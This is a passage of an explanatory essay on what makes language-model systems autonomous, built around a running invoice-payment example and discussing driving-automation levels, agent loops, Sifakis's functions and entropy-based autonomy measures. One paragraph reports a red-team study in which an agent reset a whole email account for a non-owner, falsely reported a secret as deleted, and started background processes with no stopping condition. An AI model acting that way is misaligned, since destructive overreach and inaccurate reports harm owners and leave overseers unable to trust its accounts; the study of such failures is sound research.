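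Car engineers have formally adopted this approach. SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the standard J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). According to ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, the levels apply to the driving feature engaged at the time, not to the vehicle. One car may have a Level 3 feature, which drives in heavy motorway traffic but needs a person as a fallback, and a Level 4 feature, which drives within a mapped part of a city and provides its own fallback. The level changes when the driver switches between them. The standard also lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term.

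Two more of its rules are useful outside traffic. First, emergency braking does not count as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Second, the level depends on the role the design gives a person, not on how well the person performs it. A driver who stops watching the road while Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Likewise, C remains a system with human approval even if the clerk approves every payment without reading it. The level is therefore easy to establish from the design, but it does not show whether anyone is really checking.

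Kasirzadeh and Gabriel borrowed the car levels but not the rule about features, and they grade "the AI system". J3016 covers a single well-understood job, driving, but an office system has no such fixed list of tasks. The grade of B is so debatable because whether B performs "a single automated task" or all of its tasks depends on how one divides up the work.

### Autonomous about moving, not about perceiving

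In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007), the computer scientist Eric Sanchis went further and dropped degrees altogether. He objected to definitions that require an autonomous agent to control its own actions and internal state. People do not fully control theirs either, yet nobody concludes that they lack autonomy. He thought the puzzle came from dividing the agent into too few parts.

He defines autonomy separately for each attribute, a simple property that an agent clearly has or lacks, such as mobility, perception or the ability to copy itself. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several ways of using it and can change that choice while it runs. For each attribute, an agent is either autonomous or not.

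Sanchis built an example program that travelled through a network of Linux computers, collected the names of the users logged in on each, and emailed the results to its owner. It could pick the next computer at random or follow a circular route back to its starting point. A choice module controlled its movement in two stages. First, a deterministic part kept the current way of moving or, once that had finished, selected a new one. Then a nondeterministic part, with set probabilities, kept this selection, switched to random movement, or cancelled movement, which ended the program. The program could also perceive the computer it was on and detect leftover copies of itself, but each of these functions had only one procedure and no choice module. By Sanchis's definition, the program was autonomous with regard to mobility but not perception.

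The division into attributes is convincing, but the role of chance is less so. Sanchis wanted randomness to shield the agent from any recurring form of command, and argued that an agent with only the deterministic part would be a simple program. But a random draw can make behaviour unpredictable without making it the agent's own. For example, D chooses between writing to a supplier and searching the records again. With the temperature above zero, the code draws the model's tokens partly at random, so this choice could meet Sanchis's condition. If the office set the temperature to zero, the code would always take the most probable token and D would in principle fail the condition, although the clerks might never notice a change. On Sanchis's criterion, D's autonomy would depend on a setting outside the model that has nothing to do with how well D judges invoices.

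### Declining to answer

A function can also be located in different parts of a system. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and some classifiers can abstain instead of choosing one. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) compares this with what philosophers call suspending judgement. Its main example is a classifier that labels tumours as benign or malignant from measurements such as the perimeter of the smallest cell nucleus. The classifier might abstain because a case is ambiguous or an outlier. Either way, "I don't know" may be more useful to a doctor than a guess.

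Schuster distinguishes two ways to build in this option, attached and merged abstention, and argues that they differ in how autonomously the system abstains. With attached abstention, an invoice classifier can output only "valid" or "invalid", and separate code sets aside any invoice for which neither label reaches a probability of, say, 0.9. With merged abstention, the classifier itself has learned to abstain, so "unsure" is one of its possible outputs.

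The merged classifier seems to abstain more autonomously, since no outside rule overrides its answer. In the attached version, a programmer chose the figure of 0.9 and can change it at any time. But people also chose the examples and penalties from which the merged classifier learned when to abstain, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The two versions might also set aside exactly the same invoices, in which case an office that cares only about results would have no reason to call one system more autonomous than the other. The distinction matters for questions about the classifier itself, which has the function of abstaining only in the merged version.

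### Capability and permission

Scales of autonomy tend to mix capability with permission. The difference between these is close to the one between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run without supervision, while one with many tools may have to consult its user before every action.

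Their proposed way of measuring autonomy partly undermines this separation. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a threshold T, it counts as L5. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the tasks with increasing user involvement until the agent reaches T, and assigns the level based on the least involvement needed. A poor agent whose developers gave it no means of asking for help is L5 by design, but it would fail the unaided round and could not receive that level. Raising T could also lower the level of an unchanged agent. The procedure therefore measures a mixture of design and competence, which may be what a buyer wants to know but is not what the definition describes.

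Rating capability and permitted autonomy separately avoids the problem. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates capability from C1 to C5 and permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which limits its permitted autonomy, so a C3 system may receive at most A3. They then choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable, considering whether the company can reverse the system's actions and who would answer for them. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

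The company applied the framework to two of its own systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability C4 but permit only A3, acting under supervision, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. Each of its specialised sub-agents reaches only C3, but the whole system is rated C4 because it breaks a goal into tasks and coordinates the sub-agents. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports each year. Its capability is C3, but it may only give advice (A2), because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues say the two cases demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but the paper doesn't compare errors or accidents with and without it, so the cases show only that it is usable.

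On these ratings, it is unclear how far the move from C to D raised permission. A3 allows actions without approval only if they are reversible or have some other protection. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so D stays at A3 only if the 200-euro limit counts as enough protection. Otherwise, D belongs at A4.

The ceiling is a rule for reviewers, and a system can exceed it in practice. B's model sorts invoices but does not plan, which suggests it is at about C2, where the ceiling would limit B to giving advice. B pays invoices anyway because a programmer connected it to the bank, so by this standard it is a case of over-trust.

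*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind. The study used six agents set up with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging. Each had its own virtual machine, with email, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. One agent, Ash, agreed to protect a secret for someone other than its owner. It had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset the entire email account and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. Agents also responded to passing requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

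Shapira and colleagues rated the agents on a scale from L0 to L5 devised by Reuth Mirsky, one of their co-authors. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) places a system at L2 if it handles well-defined sub-tasks alone, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. An L3 system also decides when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 system has full autonomy within constraints, and a person can override it. Shapira and colleagues concluded that their agents took actions appropriate to L4 with an L2 level of understanding. The agents could install software and rewrite their own instructions, but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

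This rating is a judgement based on selected cases, many of them deliberate attacks, so it does not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The "L4" label also does not mean that the agents worked independently most of the time. People initiated most of their actions, scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after an owner had told them to act autonomously. They asked for help with routine work but did not stop before some of the most damaging steps. The double rating also supports the Defense Science Board's objection, because it places one system at two levels of the same scale.

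Shapira and colleagues suspect that better scaffolding alone may not close the gap between competence and action. A change of settings, such as a higher payment limit for D, is enough to widen it.

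## Why a language model alone is not autonomous and a system built on it can be

Raising the payment limit in D changes what the system does in the world, but the model inside it still does only what it did in the chat window. Following a single call to the model and then adding the other components helps explain how both can be true.

### One call to a bare model

Suppose the input is "The order was for 180 euros and the invoice is for 180 euros. This invoice is". The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the call ends. "Valid" might get 0.9 and "correct" 0.06, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

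The model's only input is this text. It has no access to the date, earlier calls or information about what happened to its last output unless someone has included them in the text. It gives the same probabilities for the same text whenever it is run.

Programmers rarely see a single call of this kind. When they send a request to an AI company's server, software there runs the model once per token and returns a complete reply. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the arrangement as "one request, one model turn, and your application decides what happens next". The server may also keep intermediate results to avoid processing the same opening text twice. This cache saves time and money, but it doesn't give the model a memory or change the probabilities.

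A language model alone does not start itself. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) notes that living organisms stay internally active when nothing is happening around them, whereas a language model stays "dormant, waiting for a function call". The model also keeps no memory between calls, because its internal state depends entirely on the current contents of its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once.

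A language model alone also does not act. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. The model's output included the line "GOOGLE suzuki reaction conditions optimal". A search module recognised the first word as a command and ran the query. Without that module, the model would have produced the same text, but no search would have run.

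Finally, a language model alone cannot observe the effects of its output. In an article on evaluating agents, Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The message is true only if the airline's database contains a reservation, and the model cannot check the database unless other software gives it access.

### The agent loop

An agent loop supplies all of this. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, agents are typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". In arrangement D, the loop could look like this:

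```
when mail arrives:
    context = instructions + list of tools + saved notes + the mail
    repeat up to 20 times:
        output = model(context)
        if output contains no tool request:
            stop
        if the request needs approval:
            ask a clerk
        if the request is allowed:
            result = run the tool
        else:
            result = "not allowed"
        context = context + output + result
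    if the work is still unfinished:
        tell a clerk
```

The line with "model(context)" stands for generating a complete reply, which takes many single-token calls. The cap of 20 rounds is a stopping condition that prevents a run that has gone wrong from continuing forever.

In the following trace, a paper supplier sends an invoice for 180 euros and forgets the order number.

| Step | What happens | Component |
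|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice arrives and starts the loop | Trigger |
| 2 | Instructions, tool list, notes about the supplier and the invoice go into the context | Scaffold and memory |
| 3 | The output requests a search for open orders from this supplier | Model |
| 4 | Searches need no approval, so the search runs and finds two orders for 180 euros | Permission check, order database |
| 5 | The search result goes into the context | Scaffold |
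| 6 | The output requests a letter that asks the supplier which order the invoice is for | Model |
| 7 | The letter goes out, and a note about the open question goes into storage | Permission check, mail tool, memory |
| 8 | The next output contains no request, so the run ends | Model, stopping condition |
| 9 | The supplier answers the next day, which starts a second run with the note in its context | Trigger, memory |
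| 10 | The output requests a payment of 180 euros for order 4471 | Model |
| 11 | The sum is below the 200-euro limit, so the bank makes the transfer and returns a confirmation | Permission check, payment tool |
| 12 | The confirmation goes into the context, the next output contains no request, and the run ends | Scaffold, model, stopping condition |

The model's five outputs here were all text. Other components handled the letter and the payment, but none of them would have produced the idea of asking the supplier.

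Commercial agents work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how its product Claude Cowork might submit receipts from a business trip. It extracts the vendor and the amount from a photo of each receipt and files the expense. If the expense software rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent might ask the user whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

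The line that extends the context makes the prompt grow with every step. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's programming agent, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, enough to fill the context window. The scaffold therefore has to shorten or remove old material, which affects what the model can take into account when it produces its next output.

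Some systems keep the full record outside the program that runs the agent. Anthropic's hosted service for agents, for example, logs every model call, tool call and result this way, so an interrupted job can resume from the log. A job that lasts two days is continuous because of this log, and each call to the model could run on a different machine.

### Taking the components away

Removing one component at a time from D, and leaving the rest as it was, shows what each of them contributes.

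Without the trigger, an invoice waits until a clerk hands it to D. D then works exactly as before, so it has lost its initiative but kept its operational independence, which concerns what happens while a task is running. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found the same limit in Coscientist and similar systems, which needed little or no human help to complete a task but still needed someone to supply the initial prompt. With an automatic trigger, a person still plays that role, but earlier, when someone at the office connects the loop to the mailbox.

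D has two kinds of memory, and losing each has a different effect. If the scaffold stopped adding results to the context, the model would receive the same text in every round. It would probably request the same search until the 20 rounds ran out. D would no longer be self-sufficient, even though nobody had intervened.

If D kept its context during a run but lost its notes between runs, it could still pay simple invoices. But it would not understand the supplier's answer on the second day, and a clerk would have to explain the history. It might also pay twice when a supplier sent a reminder. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, lists loss of task state and repeated actions after an interruption among the practical failures that led developers to build today's scaffolds.

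Without tools, D can compose a letter but not send it, and it needs a person for every effect on the world, much like A. In Anthropic's business trip example, Claude without tools can likewise read the receipt but not file it. Which tools are missing also matters. With only the order search, D could find out by itself why a total was wrong but would then have to hand over to a person. With only the payment tool, it could spend money freely but could not check an order. That version would be very self-directed but not at all self-sufficient, which is a clear case of over-trust.

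Without repetition, D would produce one model output and make at most one tool call. It would search for the paper supplier's orders and stop. A programmer could write a longer sequence of calls in advance, which would make D a version of B with more steps, and it might pay most invoices with nobody watching. Operational independence is therefore possible without an agent loop. But D would lose the ability to choose among courses of action, which the Defense Science Board requires for autonomy, because it could no longer make a new plan in response to a search result the programmer hadn't foreseen.

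If D loses permission to pay without approval, it becomes C. It is no longer self-directed about payments, but it keeps all its abilities. Unlike the other components, permission can be granted separately for each action. Claude's apps, for example, let users choose whether to always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

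The timing of approval matters too. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, so its programming agent Claude Code has a "Plan Mode" that lets the user review the whole plan at the start. Suppose a clerk approves the plan "find the order, ask the supplier if necessary, pay if it matches". That system acts more independently than C during the run, although the clerk has more say beforehand.

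Without its model, the loop has no source of requests and stops at once, but another model can replace the one removed. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex harness can use any language model that offers a compatible interface. The removal test shows that D needs some model, but not whether the model's skill means that D's autonomy really belongs to the model.

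### Sifakis's five functions

Engineers divided autonomy among components before anyone ran language models in loops. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) defines autonomy as an agent's ability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. He divides this ability into five functions and assigns them to modules that exchange information.

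| Function | What it involves | How D does it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Interpreting ambiguous or messy input | The scaffold delivers the mail, and the model's output identifies the supplier, the sum and the problem |
| Reflection | Building and updating a model of the environment | The context and the notes hold what D has found out, and the language model interprets them |
| Goal management | Choosing which goals to pursue in the present situation | The office sets the main goal, and the model's output sets interim aims |
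| Planning | Finding steps that lead to the chosen goals | The model's output proposes the next step and can change course after each result |
| Self-adaptation | Adjusting behaviour, goals and planning through learning and reasoning | D saves notes on suppliers, but the office makes most larger changes |

The modules share what Sifakis calls a knowledge repository, which holds some knowledge from the system's design and some gathered while it runs. In D, the model's weights and the office's instructions are design-time knowledge, while search results and notes are run-time knowledge. The fact that the paper supplier has two open orders can only be run-time knowledge.

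Sifakis also distinguishes critical goals, which the agent must never violate, from best-effort goals, which it should meet as well as it can. For D, keeping unapproved payments below 200 euros is a critical goal, and paying before the due date is a best-effort goal. The permission check enforces the limit outside the model, so the limit holds even if the model outputs a request to pay 900 euros.

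In this account, a system's level of autonomy depends on which functions the machine performs and which it leaves to people. In D, people do much of the self-adaptation, since a clerk or programmer has to notice when something keeps going wrong. Dreaming, a feature of Anthropic's hosted service, would shift part of this work to the machine. It runs on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and user preferences in past sessions and stored notes, and revises the notes for later runs. An office that used it would have a system that adapts more by itself, though the model's weights would stay fixed.

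Sifakis considers a thermostat automated but not autonomous. It has a fixed set of goals, an explicit controller that switches the heater on and off at two temperatures, and readings that need no interpretation. A chess robot is closer to autonomous because it must choose among strategies and plan, even though its perception is trivial. For a self-driving car, all five functions are difficult.

However, he writes that an autonomous agent uses at least one of the five functions, which is a less demanding threshold than the definition. B would qualify, because interpreting invoices that every supplier lays out differently is perception. But the action that follows each label is as fixed as the thermostat's switching. The full definition, which includes coordinated goals and adaptation, fits D much better than B.

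Sifakis's separate modules don't match today's systems closely, because a single language model contributes to every row of the table. Still, the model doesn't have all five functions by itself. It does nearly all the work of interpreting an invoice, but reflection requires keeping the environment model up to date, and in D that depends on the tools that fetch the facts and the scaffold that stores them.

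### Workflows and agents

The contrast between B and D comes from *Building effective agents*, which Anthropic first published in December 2024. Anthropic's customers were using "agent" both for systems that worked independently over long periods and for systems that followed a script. Anthropic called all of them agentic systems but drew an architectural distinction between workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

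B matches a type of workflow that Anthropic calls routing, in which a model classifies an input and code sends each class to a different follow-up step. D is an agent in Anthropic's sense. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. It also says that a single well-prepared call to a model is enough for many applications.

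The distinction depends on who sets the order of steps, not on whether people intervene. B runs unattended, while Anthropic's agents may pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck. A system can also loop without setting its own order of steps. In one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, one model call writes a draft and another criticises it, repeatedly, in an order that a programmer set.

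In another pattern, a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand and gives them to other model calls. Anthropic lists this as a workflow, presumably because the code still fixes the overall sequence of dividing, delegating and combining. But the model has considerable control over what the plan contains, so the distinction between workflows and agents is one of degree.

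Liu describes the two architectures as successive phases. In 2023 and 2024, developers mostly built pipelines with explicit control flow and treated the model as a "high-quality but unreliable subroutine". Models then became much better at reasoning, planning and using tools, which made it practical for a single model to break down a goal, examine intermediate results and adapt.

Anthropic has become less consistent about what an agent is. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from 2026, defines it as "an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use", whereas the 2024 post described agents as systems. A few lines later, it lists the model as one of an agent's four components, along with tools, an environment and a harness (meaning only the instructions and guardrails, a narrower sense than usual). An agent cannot be a model and also have that model as one of its parts. *The evolution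 of agentic surfaces*, from June 2026, describes an agent as a configuration of a model, a prompt, tools and guardrails. This fits the products better, and the definition of an agent as a model is probably shorthand for a model in such a configuration.

A newer product has made the distinction harder to apply. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* announced that Claude could write scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents, which are additional model loops that each work on part of a task. Anthropic's documentation gives the difference from other ways of running a multi-step task as "who holds the plan". Normally, Claude's output determines what to start next, turn by turn. In a dynamic workflow, a script contains the loops, branches and intermediate results, and a separate program runs the script.

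If D receives 400 invoices, the model could write a script that looks up every order, compares the totals and sets mismatches aside for closer study. While the script runs, its path is as predefined as B's. But the model wrote the script for these invoices, and no programmer specified the steps, so the whole process, including writing the script, is the work of an agent.

If the office likes the result, it can save the script and run it again next December. The saved script is a fixed workflow written by a model, much as B was written by a programmer. The 2024 distinction works in such cases only if one says which part of the activity it applies to.

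According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Claude can write its own harness in this way. The documentation shows that the model still needs other people's code around it. The script has an effect only because an existing program executes it, and the subagents' tool calls go through the same permission checks as any others. The user also has some control over what triggers a dynamic workflow. A keyword in a typed prompt can request one, but the same keyword does nothing in a scheduled prompt or an automatic message from another program.

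### Is generating text already a loop?

When a bare model generates a reply, code adds each new token to the text and runs the model again on the result. The model's output thus affects its next input, and the growing text serves as a kind of memory. The process ends by itself when the code picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. The model may therefore seem to have a loop of its own, and the scaffold may seem to add only a larger version of it.

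One could answer that code outside the model runs this loop too. That is true but not very interesting, since nobody uses a model to write text without such code. The more important difference is what each loop adds to the text:

- token loop: new text = old text + token
- agent loop: new context = old context + output + result

The result of an action comes from outside the model, for example from a database, a bank or a supplier, but the model receives no outside input while it generates a reply. If the reply begins "I have paid the invoice", the model generates every later token as a continuation of that claim, whether or not any money has moved. An agent loop can correct this by including the bank's error message in the model's next input.

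Sifakis's classification of agents has a place for the token loop. The simplest kind, which he calls transformational, computes an output from an input without reference to an operating environment, and the relation between the two is enough to describe its behaviour. A complete reply fits this description whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand. (Sifakis still calls such programs agents and includes game players among them, so he is more generous with the word than many philosophers.)

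The objection holds for tasks that begin and end in text. A model with a token loop can translate a letter or solve an equation without help, and it may correct its own mistakes on the way. For those tasks, the combination has operational independence. The paper supplier's invoice is different because the decision depended on which of two orders it was for, and the starting text didn't include that information.

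### Goals in the weights

Some writers attribute some autonomy to the model's weights. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) defines autonomy as the capacity to act independently, guided by internal goals or values rather than only reacting to external stimuli. Porter concludes that a language model has "partial autonomy" because training encodes objectives and values in it. The argument relies on compatibilism, the view that someone can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, as long as they act for their own reasons.

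Porter tested the idea by giving a model a series of moral dilemmas with the temperature at zero, a setting at which the same prompt should always produce the same reply. Porter then introduced new facts, such as a personal relationship or social pressure, and prompted the model to reconsider. Its judgements changed, which Porter takes as evidence that it deliberates and responds to reasons.

This test is too easy to pass. Porter would have rejected the hypothesis if the decisions had stayed the same despite new facts and requests to reconsider. But a language model's output depends on its input by construction, so the decisions were very likely to change whether or not the model was weighing reasons. The revisions also came after new prompts from the researcher, so they were reactions to external stimuli, which Porter's definition contrasts with autonomy.

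The claim that weights encode something like goals is more plausible than the experiment. Training gives models fairly stable tendencies, and D might treat a supplier who begs for early payment differently if the office installed another model. However, a tendency has no effect unless something calls the model. Even if training had produced a strong tendency to pay on time, D would miss any payments due over a weekend when the server was off.

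Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system has goals that a designer gave it, if nature counts as the designer of animals. In their view, a system has a form of autonomous functioning if it pursues such goals without human intervention until it completes its task, and they accept that language models connected to tools have this. Agentive autonomy, the kind that philosophers associate with agents, also requires an individual to develop new goals from its own experience, as a capuchin monkey does when it learns to crack open food with a stone and then tries the stone on other objects.

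Both D and its model fail this higher standard. D may remember that a supplier often forgets order numbers, but it doesn't develop new purposes from that. The argument therefore counts against Porter's larger claims about free will but doesn't explain why D is more autonomous than the model inside it. The lower standard, autonomous functioning, explains the difference, because D continues until the invoice is settled and a model alone doesn't continue at all.

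Nisioti and colleagues also apply the word "autonomous" to systems that can act. In what they call a permissive understanding, most language-model agents are autonomous once they have some control over how to act. Some of these agents generate their own goals during a task, which would bring them closer to goal independence, the rarer property that ISO/IEC call autonomy. But those agents run a model in a loop with memory and tools, so they do not show that the weights alone are enough for autonomy.

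### Planning and persistence learned in training

A more recent objection is based on how developers train models for this kind of work. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on tasks with many steps and tool calls. A model trained this way could learn to plan, to keep going after a failure and to recognise when to ask for help. Much of what makes D independent would then be in the model's weights, and the scaffold would do little more than connect the model to its tools.

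Anthropic's accounts indicate that Claude's decision to hand control back to the user is at least partly learned, although a programmer could have written it as a rule in the scaffold. The company says it trains Claude in ambiguous scenarios and reinforces the choice to pause instead of making an assumption. It also reports that on complex tasks, Claude checks in with users about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often.

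In another case, a newer model made part of the scaffold unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared the end of its context window, which Anthropic's engineers called "context anxiety". They added context resets to the scaffold to compensate. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer rushed in this way, so the resets only added overhead.

Neither case isolates the effect of training on long tasks. Complex tasks contain more open questions, so a model might check in more often even without special training, and Anthropic gives no comparison with a model that lacked it. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in more than their training on tools. Both reports also come from the company that sells the products. Still, it is reasonable to accept that much of the planning now happens in the weights, because Liu reports that leading models have improved at reasoning, planning and tool use. The evidence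 that persistence also comes from the weights is weaker, because Liu lists forgotten state and premature task completion among the failures that remain in stronger models.

Even a model that had fully learned to persist and to ask questions would still need the loop. Persistence means requesting another step after a failure, and the model can only do this if something reports the failure and calls it again. If it is called only once, even a model trained extremely well for year-long projects produces one request and stops. A learned habit of asking questions likewise has no effect unless the scaffold delivers the question to a clerk and returns her answer.

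A system could in principle store memory in the model's weights as well. Nisioti and colleagues describe systems that generate their own training data and use it to update their weights. If D did this, its model in December would differ from its model in January. Other code would still have to collect the data, run the training and install the new weights. Nisioti and colleagues also note that training on self-generated data sometimes makes a model worse.

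Training can also take over part of permission. If the office's model usually asks before making large payments, the office might decide that the 200-euro limit is unnecessary. Unlike a fixed limit, a learned habit can cover cases nobody thought of, such as a small payment to a suspicious new account, but the model may not always follow it. The habit is also stored in that model's weights, so the office would lose it by switching to a cheaper model, while a limit in the scaffold would remain.

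## How the choice of boundary changes the answer

D keeps its notes about suppliers in a file on the office's server. One engineer might count the file as part of D, because D writes and reads it, while another might count it as part of D's surroundings, like the order database. They could then disagree about how much of D's behaviour comes from D itself, even though they are describing the same software. Mathematicians, biologists and computer scientists have all met this problem of where to draw the *system boundary*, the line between a system's components and its surroundings. Their simplest examples can be calculated by hand.

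### Autonomous equations

In mathematics, a dynamical system is a set of variables with a rule for how they change over time. The system is autonomous if the rule refers only to the current values of those variables. It is non-autonomous if the rule also depends on the time or on an input from outside:

- autonomous: dx/dt = f(x)
- non-autonomous: dx/dt = f(x, u(t))

Here x is the state of the system and u(t) is the input at time t. An empty swing moving freely is autonomous in this sense, because its current position and speed determine how it will move. If a parent pushes the swing, it becomes non-autonomous, because the same position and speed can lead to different movements depending on the push.

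The model can also include the parent, who pushes according to where the swing is. The parent's state u follows its own rule, du/dt = g(u, x). The two equations depend only on x and u, so the swing and the parent together form an autonomous system. The swing moves exactly as before, and only the boundary is different. The same step works for any input. For example, if a motor pushes the swing at fixed times, one can add a clock to the variables.

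In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, Beer (1995) applied this idea to robots and animals. He modelled an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. Each is non-autonomous, because the environment affects the agent through its senses and the agent affects the environment through its movements. Together they form one autonomous system. Beer concluded that the agent and environment, through their interaction, are in general jointly responsible for what the agent does. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, he treats the brain, body and environment together as the proper unit for studying behaviour.

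Beer still studied the parts. For *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, he used a simulated agent whose nervous system had evolved to catch circular objects and avoid diamond-shaped ones. He analysed the whole coupled system, then the interaction between agent and environment, and finally the properties of the simulated neurons. Drawing the boundary around the whole system helps to explain how the agent catches objects, and narrowing it to the neurons shows what they contribute.

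The mathematical sense of "autonomous" is much narrower than the everyday one and concerns only whether the rule has an input from outside, not supervision, tasks or goals. The two senses can give opposite answers. A self-driving car is mathematically non-autonomous because its movements depend on what its cameras pick up, while a free swing is autonomous even though it performs no task. D is also non-autonomous, since mail arrives from outside. A system without inputs would have to include the suppliers, the bank, the clerks and everyone who influences them. Beer warns in a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, that this mathematical notion explains nothing without a more specific theory.

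### Two switches

The same terms apply to machines that move in steps. Imagine two switches, A and B, each of which can be 0 or 1. At every step, A takes B's old value, and B takes the opposite of A's old value:

- next A = B
- next B = not A

If both start at 0, the pair runs through four states and returns to the beginning:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
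| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The pair needs no input and will repeat this cycle forever, so it is autonomous in the mathematical sense. A alone is not, because it only copies B. If someone held B at 1, A would change to 1 and stay there. Holding A still would stop B in the same way. Neither switch contains a rule for alternating, and they alternate only because each responds to the other.

### Autonomy in bits

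Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, put a number on this difference. They proposed what they called a tentative measure, based on entropy. Entropy, written H, is the amount of uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely states has two. Their measure is

autonomy = H(next state | environment) − H(next state | environment, current state)

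The vertical bar means "given", and "environment" includes the environment's past states. The measure is therefore how much a system's current state helps to predict its next one when the environment's history is already known.

For the two switches, assume that all four states of the cycle are equally likely at the moment of observation.

| Boundary drawn around | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given the current state as well | Autonomy |
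|---|---|---|---|
| A, with B as its environment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B, with A as its environment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A and B together | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

B's value completely determines A's next value, so A's own state adds no information and A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. The pair, taken as one system, has no environment that could help predict its next state, and its current state fully determines the next one. It therefore scores two bits, the maximum for a system with four states.

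According to Bertschinger and colleagues, the formula works well when the system can't influence its environment. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving the environment out and measuring only how much the system's current state reveals about its next one. The switches fit neither case, because A and B influence each other. Leaving B out happens to give A zero bits as well, since a 0 in A is followed by a 0 as often as by a 1.

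However, A's value is always the opposite of its value two steps earlier. Someone who recorded A without knowing that B existed could predict A perfectly from its own past, and a version of the measure that uses two steps of history would give A a score of one bit. Adding B to the recorded environment would bring the score back to zero.

For parts that influence each other in this way, Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the parts affect one another. In the switch example, setting A by hand while leaving B alone does not change A's next value. A's past predicts its future only because the information passes through B.

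Even the causal version can't always separate the system's contribution from the environment's. Suppose B changes at random and A's next value is 1 exactly when A and B now differ. Neither current value alone helps predict A's next value, but together they determine it. The formula that takes B into account gives A one bit, while the formula that leaves B out gives zero. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and accept that one cannot attribute the effect to the system or the environment alone.

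### The model and its stored context

D's model and its stored context resemble the two switches. The model's output depends on the context, and the next context depends on the output. If the temperature is zero and no mail or tool results arrive, the two together run by themselves, and each context leads to exactly one successor. This stops being true when the model searches the order database, because the result comes from outside. Including the database in the system makes it self-contained again, but only until the model writes to a supplier, who is still outside it.

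If the context is treated as the model's environment, the model scores zero bits on Bertschinger and colleagues' measure of autonomy. The context already contains the model's previous output, so that output adds nothing to a prediction of the next one. A highly capable model and one with random weights both score zero, because a model keeps nothing between calls. The score is therefore not evidence that the model contributes little.

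Unlike the switches, the stored context scores above zero on its own. The text of an invoice remains in storage whatever the model outputs next, so the present context helps to predict the following one. A paper notebook would score above zero for the same reason. Bertschinger (2009) describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and here memory raises the score even of a component that only stores text. It would be a mistake to conclude that D's autonomy is located in its storage.

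### Measuring from recorded behaviour

Calculating entropies requires a probability for every state, which is easy for two switches but hard for most real systems. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) proposed a measure that needs only recorded data. The measure adapts Granger causality, a statistical method in which one series of measurements counts as a cause of another if past values of the first improve predictions of the second.

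For autonomy, the analyst makes two predictions of the system's behaviour with linear regression. One uses only the past of the environment, and the other also uses the system's own past. The measure, G-autonomy, compares their errors:

G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's past / error variance with it)

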